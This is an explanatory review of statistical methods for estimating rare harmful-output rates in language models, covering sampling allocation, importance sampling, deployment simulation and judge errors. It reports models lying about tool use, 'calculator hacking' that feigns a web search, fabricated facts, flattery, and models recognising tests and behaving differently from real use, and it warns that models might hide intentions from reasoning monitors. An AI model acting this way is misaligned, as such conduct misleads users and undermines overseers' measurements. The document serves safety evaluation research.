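Stratifying does not lower this limit. If no stratum shows a failure, the results rule out only combinations of rates for which the expected number of failures, Σ n_k p_k, is above 3. The highest overall rate still possible is three times the largest w_k/n_k. Proportional allocation makes w_k/n_k equal to 1/n in every stratum, so the limit is again 3/n, and any other split gives a higher limit. In the three-stratum example, 2,000 passes would give a limit of 0.15% with proportional allocation and 0.22%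 with the oracle's split.

Even knowing every group's standard deviation would not solve the problem. Suppose a model fails once in a million on 99.99% of prompts and once in a hundred on the other 0.01%. The overall failure rate is about two in a million, and each group contributes about half of it. To get the standard error down to a tenth of that rate, simple random sampling needs about 50 million calls, and oracle allocation, which uses the true standard deviations, needs about 25 million.

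### Repeating one request 10,000 times

The evaluator decides which prompts to run, how many times to run each one, and how to draw the outputs. Stratified sampling mainly helps with choosing the prompts. If the prompts are fixed, each can be its own stratum, as in *Position*, and Neyman's rule then sets how many times to run each one. Many safety tests skip that decision and run each prompt once.

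In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much a single run can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark and added no tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Five small open models answered each request 10,000 times. The models also gave one "greedy" answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

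| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 answers per request.

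Judge errors could explain part of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B appeared to fail on only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge was more accurate than this. Even if every flagged Olmo answer was a mistake, the judge's error rate would be about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, judge errors would account for apparent failures on only 18% of requests for the other models, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

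### Finding failing prompts and estimating a rate

The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer keeps rising as the evaluator samples more answers per prompt, so it is not a failure rate. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Keita and Akin Broadwater ran two models on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench 2024, first five times per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the failure rate was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the rate but missed many of the prompts that can fail.

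In the short run, 4,923 prompts passed all five times, but 790 of these failed at least once in the long run. The researchers tested whether an evaluator could have predicted which ones by training a classifier on the short run's results, using each prompt's embedding and simple features of its text. To make the test fair, they scored each prompt with a classifier that had seen no other prompts from the same group of related requests.

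For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts that the classifier scored highest failed in the long run, compared with about 79 expected in a random selection of the same size. At 150 calls per prompt, the classifier's selection required 368 calls for each failing prompt found, while random selection would require 935. The gain was smaller for Gemma 3n E4B, where the top tenth contained 40 failing prompts and a random tenth would contain about 21. A much simpler rule, which ranked each prompt by its similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well as the classifier. For Qwen, it found 2.40 times as many failures as random selection, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier.

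Some of these hidden failures are probably judge errors. One of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and disagreed with about 19% of the judge's failure verdicts, and one mistaken failure verdict in 150 answers is enough to make a prompt count as failing. The Broadwaters also warn against treating the failure rate among the selected prompts as the rate for the whole population.

Methods for finding failures can come close to an oracle that maximises discoveries rather than the accuracy of an estimated failure rate. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tests language model agents, which use tools and can take actions such as making payments, and gives more weight to failures with worse consequences. With 50 trials, 6% of those available, a version of Thompson sampling achieved 86.1% of the oracle's severity-weighted discoveries, compared with 24.9% for uniform allocation.

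### How many outputs before the first failure

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many outputs a model will generate from a prompt until one is unsafe. If outputs are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the first unsafe one comes at position L or later with probability (1−p)^(L−1). For p = 0.001, this probability is at least 90% up to L = 106, so 106 is a 90% lower bound on the position of the first unsafe output.

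The evaluator doesn't know p for a new prompt, so a regression model predicts the bound from its text. Because the predictions may be too high or too low, the researchers test them on a separate set of prompts and adjust them until the bound holds about 90% of the time. This guarantee does not require the regression model to be accurate or the outputs for one prompt to be independent.

The adjustment needs its own budget, which must be divided among the prompts. To learn whether a bound of f_i holds for prompt i, the evaluator has to make up to f_i calls. Fewer would not be enough to tell, and more would add nothing. The method therefore selects each prompt with probability π_i, allows up to f_i calls for each selected prompt and none for the rest, and weights the selected prompts by 1/π_i. Minimising the average weight within the budget makes π_i proportional to 1/√f_i, capped at 1. Below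 that cap, a prompt that needs 10,000 calls is a tenth as likely to be selected as one that needs 100. Neyman's rule for unequal costs has the same square root. The evaluator must set these numbers before sampling starts, since changing them in response to the outputs would invalidate the guarantee.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings completed by Llama 3.2 1B, using a toxicity classifier to judge the outputs. The bounds held close to 90% of the time at every budget they tried. A simpler rule that ignored the prompt gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The experiment used about 30 million outputs, roughly 25 million of them to train the regression model, which has a separate budget that the method does not optimise.

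The 90% is an average over all prompts, so an evaluator who picks out the prompts with the highest bounds cannot assume that 90% of those bounds hold. The method also doesn't provide an overall failure rate, because it sets no limit on how often the model fails in the remaining 10% of cases.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Even when the evaluator chooses prompts and repeats more carefully, rare outputs may not appear in the sample. Importance sampling makes them more common. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each output to correct for the alteration. If the target model produces an output x with probability P(x) and the altered version produces it with probability Q(x), the weight is P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful outputs, divided by the number of draws.

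Suppose there are only two possible outputs:

| Output | Probability, target model | Probability, altered version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Safe | 0.9999 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

In 500 draws from the altered version, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. 500 draws from the target model have a 95% chance of containing no harmful output. Sampling from the altered version instead reduces the variance of a single draw from 0.0001 to 0.00000004, a factor of 2,500.

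The saving is much smaller for a real model, which has a vast number of possible harmful outputs, each with a different weight. Angell and colleagues built a family of altered versions for each of their five models. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that should give the most precise estimates, and drew 1,000 outputs from it for every request. These estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 outputs from the unaltered model. The researchers put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times, and report that 500 outputs are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

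They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts in response to harmless but leading questions, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The savings are hard to verify for very rare outputs, where they matter most. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 ordinary outputs contain one harmful output on average, so the reference estimate has a standard error as large as the rate itself. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference estimate was zero, and these make up more than four in five requests for Olmo-3-7B. Importance sampling takes more computation per draw, because the evaluator has to compute each output's probability under both versions. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside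 evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

### What can go wrong with the weights

An altered version that fails often can still be a poor choice. Suppose the target model has two kinds of harmful output, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered version produces A in 20% of draws but B in only 0.1%, so the weights are 0.00025 for A and 0.05 for B. In 500 draws, B has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. If B appears once, the estimate is about one and a half times the true rate. The variance is still 40 times lower than with ordinary sampling, but no longer 2,500 times lower.

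If the altered version produced B only once in a million draws, B's weight would be 50 and the variance would be 25 times higher than with ordinary sampling. Nearly every run of 500 draws would miss B, and the results would look very precise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which searches for a good altered version by changing the model's parameters, also concludes that such a version must fail often and adequately cover the different ways the target fails.

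One protection is to draw some outputs from the unaltered model. If it supplies a tenth of them, Q(x) is at least P(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10 and the variance is at most ten times that of ordinary sampling. In the example with B at one in a million, the variance would be about 4 times that of ordinary sampling instead of 25 times.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this kind of mixture to choose prompts instead of outputs, for benchmarks on which models almost never fail. It repeatedly shifts the sampling towards prompts that resemble those the model failed on. Its formula for the ideal distribution makes each prompt's sampling probability proportional to its failure rate, which is best only if a prompt always gives the same result. When results vary from call to call, it is better to sample in proportion to the square root of the failure rate, as in active testing.

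Angell and colleagues mix the two versions at every token, so the altered version can produce any output that the target can. The weights can still become large. If each token can at most double the weight, 100 tokens can multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰. Their method can also switch to the unaltered model partway through an output, after which the weight stops changing.

### Moving effort while the model is writing

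Splitting can reach rare events without altering the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes it as replacing one extremely rare event with a series of more frequent ones. If a score measures how close each sample is to a failure, the evaluator can estimate how often samples pass a low threshold, then how often those pass a higher one, and so on. A judge that only passes or fails an output can't provide these intermediate steps. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each multiply to one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at every stage, the relative standard error would be about 23%, while 6,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a similar series of increasingly severe events.

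Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to outputs that the model has only partly written. The method starts with N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps:

1. The model extends every output by a fixed number of tokens.
2. The algorithm groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure.
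3. It copies or drops outputs at random so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

When the outputs are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones.

For example, 100 partial outputs might each have a weight of 0.01, and five of them look likely to turn harmful. The algorithm makes 50 copies from these five, each with a weight of 0.001, and keeps 50 of the other 95, each with a weight of 0.019. If 10 of the 50 copies turn harmful and none of the other outputs do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, or 1%. Grouping the outputs badly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the copies of an output have, on average, the same total weight as the original.

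The researchers measured this loss of precision in a test with a small story-writing model. They estimated how often the model continued a given opening with a toxic story, in 40 runs of 14,336 outputs each. The gain is the number of ordinary outputs needed for the same precision, divided by 14,336.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, best grouping shown | 0.0000129 | 0.0000200 | 2.16 |
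| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 0.0000186 | 0.0000479 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 0.0000214 | 0.0000700 | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues' method) | 0.0000167 | 0.0000372 | 0.63 |

The last gain is not in the paper but follows from the standard deviation reported there. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and the toxicity score later. The score alone did badly because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic.

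Liu and colleagues conclude that the best versions of their method beat importance sampling, because their average estimates were closer to the reference value of 0.0000124. That value comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million, so its relative standard error is 28%. The best version's average over 40 runs has a relative standard error of about 25%. All four averages in the table are compatible with the reference, so they do not show which method is more accurate. The standard deviations are better evidence, but even the best version only halves the number of outputs needed.

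In a second test, Llama-3.1-8B answered StrongREJECT requests in five runs of 1,024 outputs each. Weighted Ensemble again came closer to the reference rates than importance sampling in the three categories reported for this model in the main results. But in two of these, the altered version used for importance sampling produced harmful answers less often than the unaltered model, when it was meant to produce them more often. The results in those two categories are therefore weak evidence about how importance sampling would perform with a well-chosen version.

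Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another toxic-story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate from about 0.00004 to 0.0003. Importance sampling reused its old outputs and underestimated the new rate by 58%, because the altered model it sampled from favored the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as failures. The Weighted Ensemble versions that used internal activations came within about 2% of the new rate.

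### Neyman's rule with new standard deviations

How an evaluator draws outputs also changes the best allocation across strata. With importance sampling, each draw in stratum k gives either zero or a weight. The average is still p_k, but the standard deviation changes to τ_k, and the cost per draw, c_k, may change too. Neyman's rule for unequal costs then makes n_k proportional to w_kτ_k/√c_k.

In the three-stratum example, suppose the budget covers 2,000 ordinary calls. The evaluator uses importance sampling for ordinary and sensitive prompts, where each draw uses as much of the budget as two ordinary calls. Adversarial prompts don't need importance sampling because the model fails on them 30% of the time. If all harmful outputs in a stratum have the same weight, τ_k is p_k√((1−q_k)/q_k), where q_k is the altered version's failure rate.

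| Stratum | p_k | q_k | σ_k | τ_k | Neyman calls before | Neyman calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0316 | 0.003 | 1,247 | 283 |
| Sensitive | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 552 | 377 |
| Adversarial | 0.30 | not used | 0.458 | 0.458 | 201 | 679 |

The standard error falls from 0.00102 to 0.00030, and the adversarial stratum goes from getting the fewest calls to getting the most. Keeping the old split would put most of the budget into ordinary prompts, where a few hundred draws are now enough.

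These figures assume that all prompts in a stratum are equally likely to fail. Importance sampling over outputs reduces only the randomness within each prompt, so differences between prompts remain. If 1% of the ordinary prompts caused all the failures in that stratum, each failing 10% of the time, τ_k could not fall below about 0.01, three times the value in the table.

Such differences can be large, even between versions of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of another. Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst failure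 probability among the rest. The predictions were good, but the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

No one appears to have tested importance sampling combined with Neyman allocation. Angell and colleagues draw the same number of outputs for every request. The Broadwaters mention that estimates like theirs could in principle guide allocation across prompts, but they use a different approach. Liu and colleagues prove that Neyman's rule gives the best split among groups of partial outputs. Each group's weight is its share of the probability, and its standard deviation is the spread of its future failure probabilities. Those standard deviations are unknown in practice, so Liu and colleagues divide the outputs equally in their experiments.

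An adaptive version would have to estimate τ_k from a pilot, and a pilot can miss rare outputs with large weights just as it can miss rare failures. In the example where the altered version produces B once in a thousand draws, the true τ is 0.0016. If a pilot of 500 draws contained no B, the estimate would be about 0.0001, and a plug-in rule would give that stratum a sixteenth of the calls it should get relative to the other strata.

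## Deployment simulation: errors that allocation cannot reduce

Better allocation reduces the error from testing only a sample of prompts, but an estimated failure rate can also be wrong because the prompts, the judge or the model's behaviour differ between the test and real use. OpenAI has measured the total error by forecasting failure rates before a model's release and checking them afterwards. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which replays real conversations with the new model.

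### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the steps:

1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations with the current model, and draw user messages from them uniformly at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
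4. Have a judge model check the reply for 20 kinds of failure, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI used simple random sampling, without stratifying the conversations or reweighting the results. Williams and colleagues mention stratified sampling only as future work, for failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* also lists LASER, a tool that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to select high-value data for safety evaluation. A failure rate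 estimated from that data would need weights to correct for the selection.

### How close the forecasts came

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a failure's true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, which the researchers made from conversations with GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

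| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common.

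OpenAI also checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. The published figure of 92% (12 of 13 cases) covers only kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody can know before release which kinds will change that much. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused failures in the past, was right in 7 of the 13 cases and 16 of the 27. Three of its six misses among the 13 were for extremist content, where the test found no failures in either model and the researchers counted the tie as wrong.

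The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it was better overall. The failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. The team revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release to make the simulation more realistic, but before any of them looked at the results.

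### Sampling error in proportion

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 replies and the evaluator makes 100,000 calls. The evaluator can expect 100 failures, with a standard error of 10% of the true rate. Halving the variance through better allocation, which is more than most published methods achieve, would bring the standard error down to 7%. But a forecast that is 1.5 times the true rate has an error of 50%.

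The total of several independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the other sources together contribute a typical error of 50% and sampling contributes 10%, the total is √(50² + 10²), or 51.0%. Halving the sampling variance lowers the total to 50.5%. Cutting the budget to 10,000 calls, which raises the sampling error to 32%, would increase the total only to 59%.

Sampling error matters more for rarer failures. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 conversations, about the number available from GPT-5.2, would contain about seven such replies. The standard error would be 37% of the rate, so chance alone could explain why the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.5. A better allocation might reduce the sampling error in a case like this.

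Adaptive allocation would not have helped with calculator hacking. At the rate seen after release, 200,000 conversations should contain about 70 cases, while the forecast of 1.7 in 100,000 corresponds to three or four. That gap is too large to be due to chance. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations and compared the simulated replies with the real ones. The users' messages came from the same traffic, so differences in the failure rate had to come mainly from the simulation. They found that the simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software differed from the system serving real users, which they have since fixed.

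Tools are harder to imitate, because the result of a web search or a command depends on the state of the outside world. In a later test with coding agents, a language model simulated the tools, and a second model tried to distinguish the real runs from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

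The variance formula for a stratified estimate leaves out all such errors. If the measured failure rate in stratum k is too high by b_k on average, the overall estimate is too high by

Σ w_k b_k.

The number of calls n_k does not appear in this expression, so the evaluator cannot reduce the error by making more calls or moving them between strata.

### Wrong stratum weights

A stratified estimate is unbiased only if the weights match the prompts that the model will receive. Suppose that a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of adversarial ones. Last month's traffic was 99% ordinary and 1% adversarial, so the evaluator estimates a failure rate of

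0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.00399.

After release the adversarial share doubles to 2%, and the true rate becomes

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.00698.

The error in the weights makes the estimate too low by 0.00299. With 100,000 calls, this is 17 times the standard error under proportional allocation (0.00018) and 26 times the standard error under Neyman allocation (0.00011). A better allocation therefore only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

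Stratifying makes this mistake easier to repair. If the failure rate within each stratum has not changed, the evaluator can recompute the estimate with the new weights without making any more calls. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.00013 under Neyman allocation and 0.00031 under proportional allocation, because Neyman allocation has already put about 12,800 calls into the adversarial stratum, compared with 1,000. This repair fails if people send the new model kinds of adversarial prompts that the old traffic did not contain.

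OpenAI's sample also left out some traffic, including business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with file attachments, and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. This amounts to giving that traffic a weight of zero. In the traffic that remained, Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may account for some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

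Evaluators outside a laboratory have to use older prompts. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, they still identified which of two models failed less often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A judge that makes mistakes

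Suppose that a judge catches a share s of real failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of acceptable replies. If the true failure rate is p, the expected measured rate is

r = sp + (1 − p)f.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of acceptable replies gives a measured rate of about 0.6%. In 100,000 calls, it flags about 600 replies, of which about 500 are acceptable. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55% to 0.65%, well above the true rate.

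These false alarms also distort an algorithm's estimates of the standard deviations, because those estimates are based only on the judge's verdicts. In the three-stratum example, a false alarm rate of 0.5% would raise the ordinary stratum's Neyman share from 62% to 79%, and most of the failures recorded in that stratum would be false alarms.

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation for the true rate, which gives p = (r − f)/(s − f). But the evaluator must know f very precisely. If people check 2,000 acceptable replies to measure a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the true failure rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 points would take about half a million checks.

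Having people check only the 600 flagged replies takes much less work, and it removes the false alarms if the human verdicts are reliable. The failures that the judge missed remain among the other 99,400 replies, and estimating their number requires a random sample of those replies. The evaluator must then again divide a budget, now of human checks, between the flagged and unflagged strata.

Judges built to catch misuse can have even higher false alarm rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses its own conversations. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the true rate were 0.1%, the system would flag about 1.1% of conversations, and 93% of those flags would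 be false alarms. That can be acceptable in a first filter for further review, but the raw share of flagged conversations would be useless as an estimate of the failure rate.

OpenAI's judges must have made far fewer false alarms in some categories. They flagged extremist content in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of GPT-5.2's real replies, so the false alarm rate there cannot have been much higher than that. But the flag rate doesn't show how many failures the judges missed. If a judge missed half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly even though both were half the true rate. The factor of 1.5 therefore measures how well OpenAI predicted its judges' verdicts, and the error relative to the true failure rates could be larger.

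For some failures, such as presenting a made-up fact as true, OpenAI's judges also read the model's private reasoning, which people outside the company usually cannot see. When Williams and colleagues withheld this reasoning from the judges in the WildChat test, the average error for these failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. They warn that the judges could become less accurate if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

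### A model that suspects a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test prompts and fails on those at a rate q instead of its usual p. The measured rate is then (1 − a)p + aq. If the model recognises every prompt, the test provides no information about p.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the records from conventional evaluations. Some of the real conversations looked like tests because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Even if GPT-5.2 had never failed in the simulated conversations that it labelled as tests, the measured failure rate would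 be about 5% too low, and most of that error would cancel if it also never failed in the real conversations that it labelled as tests.

These figures measure how well the model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it suspects one unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched its reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from two groups of conventional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

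*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what would be expected if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure improved its results if the description was correct and made them worse if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

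An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a test gives a lower limit on the failure rate, and cannot correct every model's result by the same amount. The size of the error depends on what each model infers is being tested, and evaluators need data from real use to measure it.

### What the laboratories advise

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which people or models search for bad behaviour. Deployment simulation is part of the monitoring. In its June post, OpenAI recommended real conversations for estimating how often failures occur in ordinary use, and targeted prompts for failures that are rare but severe.

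Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim about safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. It distinguishes between prompts that ask for something harmful and benign requests with a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A sample of only malicious requests would miss the second kind. Anthropic also wants evaluations to measure how severe the harm would be, which a pass/fail verdict leaves out.

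Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a failure and to explain why it matters. It also asks them to measure both harm and unnecessary refusals. Otherwise, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Ordinary prompts may cause few harmful replies but many unnecessary refusals, so the two rates may need different allocations.

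Williams and colleagues recommend that developers publish their forecasts before release, check them afterwards with the same judge, and report how accurate they were. They also stress that each forecast applies only to the mix of conversations used to make it. The error bars on their own charts cover only sampling error. For a forecast of 100 failures per 100,000 replies, based on 200,000 conversations, the usual 95% interval would run from 86 to 114. But based on the median error of OpenAI's past forecasts, there is about an even chance that the rate after release would fall outside the range of 67 to 150 per 100,000.
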